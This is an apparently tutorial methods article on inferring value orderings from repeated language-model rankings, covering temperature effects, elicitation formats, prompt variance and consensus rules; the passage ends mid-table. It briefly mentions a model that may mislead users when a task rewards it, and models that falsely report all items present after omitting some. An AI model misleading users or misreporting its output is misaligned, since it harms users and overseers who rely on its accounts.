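# Inferring stable value orderings from noisy repeated language model rankings

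## What is estimated when a language model ranks values many times?

A language model is a program that continues text, and chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. To find out which values a model favours, researchers often give it a list of values and ask it to put them in order of importance. The reply is a ranking, a complete order of the listed items without ties. A paired choice is the same task with only two items, from which the model picks one. The items here are values such as honesty or fairness, though the same methods work for films, countries or airports.

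When a researcher asks a language model to rank the same values twice, the two rankings often differ. Statisticians see the same problem with panels of judges and with voters. They commonly assume that a latent ordering, an unobserved order of the items, lies behind the varying answers, and they estimate it from many of those answers. A language model's answers all come from one source, which makes them easy to collect but also makes it less obvious what is being estimated.

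### Twenty rankings of four values

The following data are invented to give every method the same small example. A researcher writes one prompt asking a model to rank honesty (H), care (C), fairness (F) and autonomy (A) from most to least important, and sends it once in each of 20 new conversations. Each answer is one sample.

| Ranking | Times given | Kendall distance from HCFA |
|---|---|---|
| HCFA | 7 | 0 |
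| HFCA | 4 | 1 |
| CHFA | 4 | 1 |
| HCAF | 2 | 1 |
| FHCA | 2 | 2 |
| AFCH | 1 | 6 |

The Kendall distance in the last column is the number of item pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. For example, the distance between HCFA and FHCA is 2, because fairness is below honesty and care in the first ranking and above both in the second, while the other four pairs agree. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the largest possible distance for four items is 6. AFCH is at this distance because it is the exact reverse of the most common ranking. It might be an extreme accident of sampling, or it might be a different kind of answer, such as a list that starts with the least important value.

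Counting pairs gives another view of the same 20 answers:

| Pair | Samples with the first item higher | Samples with the second item higher |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and care | 15 | 5 |
| Honesty and fairness | 17 | 3 |
| Honesty and autonomy | 19 | 1 |
| Care and fairness | 13 | 7 |
| Care and autonomy | 19 | 1 |
| Fairness and autonomy | 17 | 3 |

Honesty wins all its comparisons and autonomy loses all of its own. Care against fairness is the close one, at 13 to 7.

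### Why the same question gives different rankings

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes how it produces them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The decoder, the part of the software that selects tokens, then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Under fixed numerical conditions, the same text always produces the same scores, so only the draw is random. A ranking is therefore a series of draws, each of which affects the scores for later tokens. If "care" is drawn first, for example, the model scores everything after it based on text that begins with "care".

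Temperature is the setting that makes these draws more or less concentrated on the likeliest tokens. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low T stretches the differences between scores and a high T shrinks them. In a worked example with four candidate tokens, Hydari and Iqbal give the leading token a probability of 0.453 at temperature 2, 0.637 at temperature 1 and 0.869 at temperature 0.5. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding).

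For a paired choice that the model answers with a single token, the effect follows from one line of algebra. Dividing the probability of "care" by that of "fairness" cancels the sum and leaves

ln(p(C)/p(F)) = (z(C) − z(F))/T.

The left side is the log odds of the choice, and it scales with 1/T. Suppose the model picks care 65% of the time at temperature 1, matching the 13 to 7 split above. The odds are 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so the log odds are about 0.62. At temperature 0.5 the log odds double to 1.24, a share of about 77.5%. At temperature 2 the share falls to about 58%, and at temperature 0 the model always picks care. The scores are identical throughout, so one researcher could correctly report that the model chose care every time and another that it did so 65% of the time, only because they used different temperatures. Temperature 0 also hides how strong a preference is, since a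 65% choice and a 99% choice both become unanimous.

A change in temperature affects full rankings more sharply, because it acts at every draw. Suppose the 20 rankings were sampled at temperature 1, their shares equal the model's probabilities, and the model writes each ranking from the top down, with one token per value. Honesty comes first in 13 answers, care in 4, fairness in 2 and autonomy in 1. Halving the temperature squares these shares and rescales them to sum to one, which raises honesty from 65% to 89%. Among the answers that put honesty first, care comes second in 9 and fairness in 4, and squaring changes that ratio to 81 to 16. Among those that start with honesty and care, fairness comes third in 7 and autonomy in 2, and the ratio becomes 49 to 4. Multiplying the three probabilities gives HCFA a probability of 69% at temperature 0.5, up from 35% at temperature 1. The reversed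 ranking drops from 5% to about 0.5%. The average Kendall distance from HCFA, a simple measure of dispersion (how widely the samples scatter around their centre), falls from 1 to about 0.36. Care now ranks above fairness in 83% of the answers, compared with 77.5% in the paired choice, so the one-token rule does not apply to whole rankings.

Temperature can change which ranking is most common. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model puts honesty first in 40% of its answers, split evenly among four rankings, and puts care first in 35%, always with the same ranking. The most common ranking would then be the one that begins with care, since each honesty ranking would appear in only 10% of answers, but at temperature 0 every answer would begin with honesty.

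Temperature mostly affects how much single answers vary, and usually has little effect on their average. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which deals with air-travel destinations, the overlap between top-five lists (shared entries divided by all entries on either list) was 0.93 at temperature 0.2 and 0.81 at temperature 1. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports a ranking of 15 countries by the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8. Each aggregate ranking had a mean Spearman correlation of at least 0.976 with the one at temperature 1 (a correlation of 1 means identical order). The benchmark *GYROval* (2026), which places models on two scales of cultural values, found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended settings for any of eleven models.

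Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, then repeated the exercise at a requested temperature of 0. The answers became more uniform for 58 models. Answers from the remaining 47 varied as much as before. That group contains all the Claude models in the test, along with OpenAI's GPT models since GPT-5. Developers document such restrictions in their guides to several models. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 for a temperature other than the default. Google ignores the parameter on Gemini 3.6 Flash and plans to return an error in later generations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the parameter whenever the model reasons before answering, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. The spread of rankings from such a model therefore partly reflects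 a choice by its provider. The one-token formula also does not hold when a model reasons, because the model samples hundreds of tokens before its answer and each can affect the result.

A low temperature does not guarantee identical answers either. By the formula, a 65% choice at temperature 1 becomes a 95.7% choice at 0.2, so about one in five sets of five runs would still not be unanimous. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times per query at temperature 0.2 on a task of matching emojis to messages. More than half of the queries drew inconsistent answers, although both models were highly consistent at mathematics. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models do not always give the same answer even at temperature 0. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this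 to rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which in turn depends on which other requests share the batch. When the two top scores nearly tie, these tiny differences can change which one is chosen. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such numerical variation hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 and matters most between 0.2 and 0.8. A close choice, such as care against fairness, falls in that range.

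### Three targets of estimation

A researcher with a pile of rankings may be after any of three quantities, and "stable" means something different for each.

The answer distribution is the narrowest of these quantities. It is the set of probabilities of all 24 possible rankings for one exact prompt, one model version and one set of sampling settings. The 20 invented answers estimate it directly, with HCFA at 35%. Individual answers can vary widely while this distribution stays fixed. Stability can therefore mean that single answers repeat, or that a fresh batch of samples would lead to the same ordering. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences through paired choices, tests the two separately. One test presents the same pair of films ten times at temperature 0 and requires that, on average, at least 95% of the answers match the majority.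 The other compares whole rankings from repeated runs and requires a mean rank correlation above 0.80. A model that split 65 to 35 on most pairs would fail the first test but could still pass the second, because enough answers with that split would produce the same order each time.

A broader target is the ordering derived by averaging the model's answer distributions over equivalent prompts. These prompt variants differ in wording, item order or labels but not in meaning. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) use a similar method for questions about support or opposition. They average the probability of each answer over several paraphrases and take the answer with the highest average as the model's answer. For this target, an ordering is stable if it stays the same from one variant to another, which repeating a single prompt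 cannot show. Another 20,000 samples from the invented prompt would estimate one term of the average very precisely but leave the others unknown.

This target also depends on which prompts are judged equivalent. The film study used four wordings of its preference question and expected one to produce a different ranking, because it asked what would suit an audience instead of which film was better. Moore and colleagues measured consistency separately across paraphrases, across related questions on a topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended use, and across translations. Over more than 8,000 questions, they found large models reasonably consistent on all four, and more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on euthanasia.

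The most ambitious target is a disposition, a tendency that shows in behaviour as well as in answers about values. A model disposed to put honesty above care, for example, will tend to tell a user an unwelcome truth even when a kind evasion is available and nobody has mentioned a ranking. Zhang and colleagues come close to this idea when they define a model's values as a latent, stable preference structure that its subjective judgments reflect "across diverse contexts". A disposition is stable if the ordering still predicts what the model does when the situation changes, which is a much harder condition to meet than getting the same ordering from a second batch of samples. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changing the temperature produced a statistically significant shift in at most 10% of comparisons, whereas changing the context of use did so in 37%.

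Evidence on this target usually does not cover how models act. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the value preferences that models state in short answers with those inferred from their longer arguments. It also measures how well ten long answers to the same question, sampled at temperature 0.9, agree with one another. They agreed better on everyday moral dilemmas than on questions about technology, crime or politics. A long argument is closer to ordinary use than a ranked list, but it is still a statement about values, and a model that argues well for honesty may still mislead a user when a task rewards doing so.

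## How should the rankings be collected?

Researchers can infer an ordering from complete rankings, rankings of small subsets, paired choices or separate ratings of each value (from 1 to 5, for example). The elicitation format affects how much information each model call provides and which errors enter the data.

### Four formats compared

The formats differ most in cost when the list is long. *Mind the Gap* uses 16 values, so the table takes that number.

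| Format | Pairs compared per call | Calls to cover 16 values | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 120 | 1 | Omitted or repeated items, reversed scale, copying the listed order |
| Ranking of six values | 15 | 16 (every pair appears twice) | The same, with fewer items to lose |
| Paired choice | 1 | 120, or 240 with both orders | Position bias, refusals |
| Rating | None directly | 16 | Ties, uneven use of the scale |

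*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that compares all 16 values in pairs, using five question templates. If every template covers every pair in both orders, that takes 1,200 calls before any question is repeated. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote sets of seven statements, each more desirable than the one before, and had GPT-5.5 check the intended order. Comparing all pairs in both orders took 42 calls per set, while asking for the whole ranking took one.

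A ranking of 16 values implies 120 pairwise comparisons, but it gives less information than 120 separate choices because all the comparisons come from one answer. If the model happens to rank an unlikely value first, that affects all 15 comparisons involving that value.

Long lists are also harder for the model. When *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to put US presidents in order, the model sometimes left out names or added new ones, and the share of exactly correct lists fell sharply as the lists grew. In *Card Sorting Simulator* (2025), models dropped or duplicated cards and then sometimes stated that every card was present. A program therefore has to check each answer. *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for ranking documents, counts three kinds of malformed answer: wrong format, repetition and missing items. *SortBench* (2025) also counts added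 items.

Discarding incomplete rankings is safer than placing the missing items last. *Likert or Not* (2025), which found more format errors in rankings of documents than in single scores, retried failed calls up to three times and put any document without a valid rank last. That is reasonable for a search engine, but with values it would turn a formatting error into evidence that the model ranks fairness low. Discarding incomplete rankings could still bias the results, because omissions may not be random; GPT-4.1, for example, left out James Polk and Andrew Jackson more often than other presidents.

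A reversed scale is harder to detect because the answer looks valid. If the AFCH answer among the 20 invented rankings lists values from least to most important, correcting it gives HCFA an eighth vote and widens care's lead over fairness from 13–7 to 14–6. Researchers can also reverse a scale themselves. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice and recorded the chosen person as the "winner", so a high score means less protection, as they state in the paper.

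Paired choices avoid omissions and are easy to answer, but they can force a preference where the model would otherwise express none. *GYROval* cites a spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side. The same review finds that the effect of forced choice is disputed. One study found that choices become closer to random after correction for order and label effects, and another found that cultural effects grow stronger without forced choice. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced largely the same associations between personality traits and strategies whether it chose one of three strategies or rated each from 1 to 5.

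Asking only for the favourite is a poor way to collect rankings, because even many repeats can reveal almost nothing about the other options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked Llama-3.3-70B for a single travel destination 300 times and got only two different answers. When asked once for a whole distribution of destinations, the model named 35, although a stated distribution may not match the model's actual choices.

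### Ratings against rankings in VALUEFLOW

Ratings need few calls, and each call is simple. But a 4 from one model, or under one wording, may not mean the same as a 4 from another. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same documents, and differences among the documents explained on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings directly with rankings. For each value in Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as benevolence or security, several language models judged how strongly each of 10,000 short texts supported or opposed the value. The models rated texts from −10 to 10 and, separately, ranked them by their support for the value. A Plackett-Luce model, a statistical model of rankings, then converted many of these rankings into scores on the same scale.

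| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance of a text's score across models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips between support and opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Mean change in score after a paraphrase | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

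Rankings did better on every measure, most clearly on disagreement between models. Part of that gain may come from averaging and rescaling, since each ranking-based score pools many comparisons. The gains in agreement with human labels are smaller but stronger evidence for rankings, because a method can be stable and wrong. Even with rankings, 29% of cases involved a sign flip. The models judged texts against one value at a time, and the scores are not comparable between values. The experiment therefore supports comparison as a format, but it did not test ranking values against each other, such as honesty against care.

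In Kim and colleagues' study, the best number of items to compare at once depended on the purpose. To build their database, they tested 15 paired choices against six rankings of five texts, which kept the number of items shown constant. The pairs agreed notably better with human labels, and accuracy levelled off at about 30 repeats. To score a new text quickly, they compared it with texts whose scores they already knew. For the same number of comparisons, rankings of six approached the final estimate much faster than pairs did, and three such rankings came within one point of it on the 20-point scale. However, this shows how efficiently the method reaches its own final estimate, not how well it agrees with human labels, on which pairs did better in the database test. For a long list of values, groups of about six are a sensible default, with paired choices to check the close cases.

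Averaging can also improve ratings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had language models judge 4,676 contests between chatbots. With one judge and one prompt, ratings matched the human vote in 67.0% of cases and paired choices in 68.3%. Averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement to 72.5% for ratings and 69.6% for paired choices. The comparison is rough because the two formats may not have produced a winner in the same contests.

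### Shuffling, relabelling and rewording

Counterbalancing means varying irrelevant features of the question so that their effects cancel. The most important of these is the order of the items. If the invented prompt listed the values as honesty, care, fairness and autonomy, the most common answer, HCFA, repeats the list. Twenty answers to that prompt would then not show whether the model prefers that order or is copying it.

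Four values can be listed in 24 orders, but four of these are enough to balance the main effects: HCAF, CFHA, FACH and AHFC. Each value appears once in every position, and above every other value in two of the four lists. For longer lists, it is simpler to randomize the order for every call.

A paired choice has only two orders, so each can be used equally often. Suppose a model picks care in 75% of answers when care comes first and in 55% when it comes second. Using both orders equally gives an average of 65%, while a researcher who always listed care first would report 75%. The two shares should be recorded separately, because a model that always picks the first option averages 50%, just like a model with no preference. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of models judging texts, position bias occurs mostly on close pairs, which are the ones that decide an uncertain ordering.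 Kim and colleagues found marked position bias in several judges and chose Gemma 3 27B because its choices were closest to an even split.

Labels such as "A" and "B" can bias choices regardless of which items they mark, so researchers swap them or draw them at random. Chawla and colleagues presented every pair of items in both orders, with random letters as labels and under four wordings. With 50 items, that makes 9,800 calls for each round of sampling. They parsed only the final choice and discarded answers that named neither label.

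Paraphrases need more care, because a new wording can change the question. Two of the four wordings in that study cast the model as a professional, such as a comedian judging jokes. For a question about values, "you are an ethicist" could plausibly have a legitimate effect on the answer. Messing requires variants to keep the task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring the same. In Messing's multiple-choice example, four wordings produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its responses were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

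### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

When a model answers a paired choice with a single token and without reasoning first, a researcher may not need to sample, because some software reports the token probabilities directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using these probabilities where possible because doing so eliminates sampling noise.

The raw token probabilities need some cleaning. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) discards tokens that are not valid answers and allows for different written forms of the same answer. For example, if "care" has probability 0.50, "Care" 0.08, "fairness" 0.31 and everything else 0.11, the share for care is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.31), or about 65%. The result still depends on the wording. In *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), replacing "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false"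 shifted probabilities by about 0.1, but the order of the items stayed stable.

The same method extends to short rankings. If each value is one token, the probabilities of the successive choices multiply, as in the temperature example. Computing the probabilities of all 24 rankings of four values takes 17 readings: one at the start, four after the first choice and twelve after the second. Sixteen values have about 21 trillion rankings, so sampling is the only practical method there. Researchers can read every token's probability in a model they run themselves, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* notes that most hosted services show probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. *MORABLES* (2025) could not obtain any probabilities from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested.

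Models that reason before answering need sampling for a more basic reason. If r is one possible chain of reasoning, then

p(care) = Σᵣ p(r) × p(care given r).

The sum covers too many possible reasoning chains to compute in full, so the researcher has to sample many chains and average the resulting probabilities. A single chain r gives only one value of p(care given r), which may be near 1 because that chain supports care. Another chain might support fairness.

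Turning reasoning off would make the probabilities readable but could change the model's preferences, so an ordering measured that way may not hold when the model reasons. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether making a statement more desirable ever caused a model to choose it less often. The share of cases with no such reversal rose from 41.3% to 58.6% when they turned on reasoning in GPT-5.4, and from 25.3% to 58.2% in its smallest version.

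### Dividing the calls among prompts

Even exact probabilities for one prompt describe only that prompt. To estimate an ordering across equivalent prompts, the researcher has to decide how to divide the model calls between new prompts and repeats of the same prompt.

Let pᵥ be the probability that care beats fairness under prompt variant v, and let μ be the average of pᵥ over all equivalent prompts. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines its target in this way: two equally weighted prompts with win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a target win rate of 0.75. Score each sample 1 if care wins and 0 if fairness wins. The score then splits into three parts:

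score = μ + (pᵥ − μ) + (score − pᵥ).

The middle part is the effect of the wording, which all samples from that prompt share. The last part is sampling noise, which is new in every sample. With P prompts drawn independently and S samples from each, the mean win rate averages P independent wording effects and PS independent pieces of noise. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, so

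variance of the mean win rate = (between-prompt variance)/P + (within-prompt variance)/(PS).

The within-prompt variance is the average of pᵥ(1 − pᵥ). The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and μ.

Suppose the win rates of different prompts have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the between-prompt variance is 0.01, and the within-prompt variance is 0.24. These figures fit a pair that is evenly matched on average. A budget of 1,000 calls then gives the following results:

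| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Between-prompt term | Within-prompt term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01000 | 0.00024 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00200 | 0.00024 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.00050 | 0.00024 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00010 | 0.00024 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00024 | 0.016 |

The within-prompt term is the same in every row because the total number of samples does not change. With one prompt, the standard error cannot fall below 0.10, even with a million calls or exact probabilities. Using 20 prompts instead cuts the standard error by almost three quarters without adding calls.

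In theory, one sample from each of 1,000 prompts would be best, but someone has to write and check every prompt. If a new prompt costs as much as c calls, the most economical number of samples per prompt is the square root of c × (within-prompt variance)/(between-prompt variance). With c = 100, this is √2,400, or about 49, close to the 50 in the table.

Lowering the temperature does not help. Miller warns that it can turn sampling noise into differences between questions, which repeating the questions cannot reduce, and the same applies to prompts. At temperature 0, every prompt has a win rate of 0 or 1. If care wins on half the prompts, the between-prompt variance rises from 0.01 to 0.25, and the standard error with 20 prompts rises from 0.027 to 0.112.

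### Repeats mistaken for independent evidence

Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one unit, here the prompt, as if they came from separate units. Suppose one prompt, sampled 1,000 times, gives care a 62% win rate. The usual formula for 1,000 independent answers gives a standard error of about 0.015, which puts the result almost eight standard errors above 50%. Including the wording effect raises the standard error to 0.10, which puts the result only 1.2 standard errors above 50%, so the prompt might simply be one that favours care.

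The standard measure of this loss is the intraclass correlation, the between-prompt share of the total variance, which here is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.24) = 0.04. Dividing the total number of samples by 1 + (S − 1) × 0.04, where S is the number of samples per prompt, gives the equivalent number of independent answers. The 1,000 repeats of one prompt are equivalent to about 24 independent answers, and 20 prompts with 50 samples each are equivalent to about 338. When the correlation is high, repeats add almost nothing. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a coding benchmark. At those values, even unlimited runs of one problem are equivalent to fewer than two independent observations.

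The repeats may be independent draws from one prompt's answer distribution, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) acknowledges. If the goal is to estimate that distribution, the between-prompt term does not apply and the small standard error is correct. But it is a mistake to use that standard error for a claim about the model's values in general.

Messing shows that the mistake gets worse with more data. In a simulation based on the chatbot contests, 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 contests, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that one judge and prompt. Wording is not always the main source of variance. In Messing's safety example it contributed less than 0.5%, far less than the choice of judge. The 0.10 in the calculation above is an assumption, which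 a pilot study should replace with an estimate.

A pilot needs several prompts, because the between-prompt variance can't be estimated from only one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that standard methods understate the error when there are few groups. The variance of the observed win rates across prompts includes sampling noise, so the analyst subtracts (within-prompt variance)/S to estimate the between-prompt variance.

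### A collection protocol

For the four invented values and a budget of about 1,000 rankings, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Before the first call, write down the target, the format, the rules for excluding answers and the planned comparisons. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering such plans in advance, because it is so easy to try many prompts and settings.
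2. Write 20 wordings that keep the same task, answer format and reasoning setting. Ask a second person to remove any that change the question.
3. Assign five wordings to each of the four balanced orders. If the items need labels, draw random letters for every call.
4. Ask for an answer with named places from "most important" to "least important", so that a reversed list is easier to detect.
5. Run a pilot of 10 samples per wording, each in a new conversation, at the temperature of interest. Save the full answers, the date, the model version and all settings.
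6. Check by program that every value appears exactly once. Retry a failed call once, never fill in a missing value, and report failures separately for each wording.
7. Estimate both variances for each pair of values. If the between-prompt term is larger, add wordings. Otherwise add samples, up to about 50 per wording.
8. For close pairs such as care and fairness, add paired choices in both orders under every wording, and analyse them separately from the rankings.
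9. Calculate each pair's win rate within each wording, then average the 20 rates. Their standard deviation divided by √20 is the standard error. The six pairs in a ranking come from the same call, so any resampling of the data should keep whole rankings together and draw whole wordings.

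## How are many rankings reduced to one ordering and a measure of scatter?

A consensus ranking is the single ranking that best represents a set of rankings under a stated rule. Most such rules come from election theory, where the rankings are ballots and the items are candidates. The three most common are named after Jean-Charles de Borda, Arthur Copeland and John Kemeny. Neither these rules nor the usual measures of scatter require assumptions about how a language model produces its answers.

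### Three rules on the same 20 answers

The Borda rule orders items by their mean rank. In the 20 invented answers, honesty is first 13 times, second six times and fourth once, so its mean rank is 29/20, or 1.45. An equivalent method gives an item one point for every item ranked below it in each answer.

Under the Copeland rule, an item gains a point for each item it beats in more than half of the samples and loses a point for each item that beats it in more than half. The size of the majority doesn't matter, so care gains one point for beating fairness 13 to 7 and one point for beating autonomy 19 to 1.

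| Value | Mean rank | Borda points | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.45 | 51 | 3 |
| Care | 2.15 | 37 | 1 |
| Fairness | 2.65 | 27 | −1 |
| Autonomy | 3.75 | 5 | −3 |

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the answers. For HCFA, this total is the number of minority votes on the six pairs, 5 + 3 + 1 + 7 + 1 + 3 = 20, or a mean distance of 1.0 per answer. No ranking can have a smaller total, because HCFA matches the majority on every pair. The next best ranking, HFCA, swaps care and fairness and has a total of 26. Random rankings would be a mean distance of 3.0 from any ranking fixed in advance, since they would differ from it on half of the six pairs on average.

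All three rules therefore give HCFA, and all three use the same input, the table of pairwise counts. Honesty's 51 Borda points, for example, are the sum of its 15, 17 and 19 wins. A researcher can therefore apply the rules to paired choices as well as to full rankings, or to win rates averaged over several prompt wordings. The averaged rates are the better input when some wordings produced more valid answers than others, because averaging gives each wording equal weight.

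The Kemeny ranking is also the maximum-likelihood centre of the Mallows model, a probability model built on Kendall distance.

### Cycles, and other reasons the rules disagree

Majority preferences between pairs of values do not always form a single ordering. Suppose a model ranks only honesty (H), care (C) and fairness (F), and gives HCF eight times, CFH seven times and FHC five times. Honesty then beats care by 13 to 7, care beats fairness by 15 to 5, and fairness beats honesty by 12 to 8. These majorities form a cycle even though each individual ranking is a valid order.

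The three rules give different results for this cycle. Copeland ties all three values because each has one win and one loss. Kemeny gives HCF, which contradicts only the weakest majority and has 24 disagreements, compared with 26 for CFH. Borda gives CHF because care has a mean rank of 1.90 and honesty 1.95, even though honesty beats care in 13 of the 20 answers.

With paired choices, a cycle can appear in a single pass through the pairs, because nothing forces the separate answers to be consistent. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured this with a statistic from the 1940s, the coefficient of consistency. It counts circular triads, sets of three items in which each beats one of the others. If item i beats sᵢ of the n items, the number of circular triads is

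T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2,

and the coefficient is 1 − T/Tmax, where Tmax is the largest number possible. Suppose honesty, care and fairness form a cycle and each beats autonomy. The win counts are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so T = 4 − 3 = 1. Four items allow at most two circular triads, so the coefficient is 0.5. That isn't impressive, since coin flips would also average 0.5 with four items. With 16 items they would average only 0.17, which makes the coefficient much more useful for long lists.

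An ordering can change from run to run even when the coefficient is high. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, a method that picks a random order on every run and answers all pairs accordingly would be perfectly consistent within each run but have no agreement between runs. They found a milder version of this in real models. When ranking households for homelessness services and patients for emergency care, a Llama model had the fewest circular triads, but a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings from run to run. The coefficient is always 1 for sampled full rankings, so it cannot measure their scatter.

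Borda and Kemeny can also differ without any cycle. If 12 answers are HCF and eight are CFH, honesty beats both care and fairness by 12 to 8, so Kemeny and Copeland give HCF. But care is never lower than second, and its mean rank of 1.6 is better than honesty's 1.8, so Borda gives CHF. If the researcher removes fairness from the list and the remaining order in each answer stays the same, Borda puts honesty first. The Borda order of two values can thus depend on which other values are on the list. Kemeny has the same weakness, but only when there is a cycle.

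Strong stochastic transitivity rules out such conflicts. This condition requires that if honesty beats care and care beats fairness, then honesty beats fairness by at least the larger of those two majorities. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) note in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* that Borda, Copeland and Kemeny then have the same unique solution. The 20 invented answers meet the condition. Honesty beats care in 75% of them, care beats fairness in 65%, and honesty beats fairness in 85%, with similar results for the other triples. The example with 12 and eight answers fails the condition because care beats fairness in every answer but honesty beats fairness in only 60%, not the required 100%.

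The choice of rule often matters little when there is plenty of data. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ranks language models by their results on mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each problem, and compares 71 ranking methods with a reference method. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, the mean Kendall correlation (tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones) with the reference ranking was 0.94, and 20 methods matched it exactly. The differences were larger with a single attempt per problem. The Nanson rule, which repeatedly drops items with weak Borda scores, then came closest to its own full-data ranking, but its correlation with the reference was only 0.81, so a rule's consistency with itself doesn't show that its order is correct.

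For a list of values, Kemeny is a reasonable default because it follows clear majorities and still produces an ordering when the majority preferences form a cycle. Computing Borda as well takes very little computation, and pairs that the two methods order differently need a closer look.

### Computing a Kemeny ranking

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Checking every order is easy for four items, which have 24 possible orders, but infeasible for 30. But the difficulty depends heavily on the data, as Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues (2012) showed in *Consensus ranking under the exponential model*, using a search that builds the ranking from the top down.

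The penalty for placing an item next is the total number of votes that put each remaining item above it. In the invented data, the penalty for first place is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 for honesty, 23 for care, 33 for fairness and 55 for autonomy. The search always extends the unfinished ranking with the lowest penalty, so it starts with honesty. Placing care second adds 8, placing fairness third adds 3, and placing autonomy last adds nothing, for a total of 20. Any ranking that starts with another item has a penalty of at least 23, so the search can stop without completing any of those 18 rankings.

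When the answers cluster tightly, one branch at each step disagrees with them much less than the others do, so the search examines few alternatives. Approximate methods also work well in that case. Meilă and colleagues drew 5,000 rankings from a moderately concentrated distribution, and for up to 40 items every approximate method they tried, including ordering by mean rank, recovered the true central ranking. If the answers are close to random, or split between opposed groups, many branches disagree with them by nearly the same amount, and the exact search may have to examine most of the branches.

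An exact solution would not help much when the answers are nearly random. In samples of 100 rankings from an almost uniform distribution, the true centre was never the ranking with the smallest total distance to the sample. Thousands of orders fit such data almost equally well, and the best-fitting one mostly reflects noise.

Lists of values are usually short enough for a program to find the best ordering exactly. The penalty for placing an item next depends on which items are already in place but not on their order, so the program only has to store the best arrangement of each subset. For 16 values, that means 65,536 subsets instead of trillions of orders. The calculation takes about half a million additions, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second, however scattered the rankings are.

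### How many bad answers does it take?

Some answers will be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's preferences. The reversed ranking AFCH in the invented set may be one of them. All three rules still produce HCFA when it is removed. More errors of the same kind would eventually change the result, and the number needed depends on the rule and the error.

If a fault replaces some of the seven HCFA answers with a different ranking, the close pair, care and fairness, changes places first.

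| Replacement for HCFA | Replacements before Borda puts fairness above care | Replacements before Copeland and Kemeny do |
|---|---|---|
| AFCH (reversed list) | 6 | 4 |
| FHAC (fairness first, care last) | 3 | 4 |

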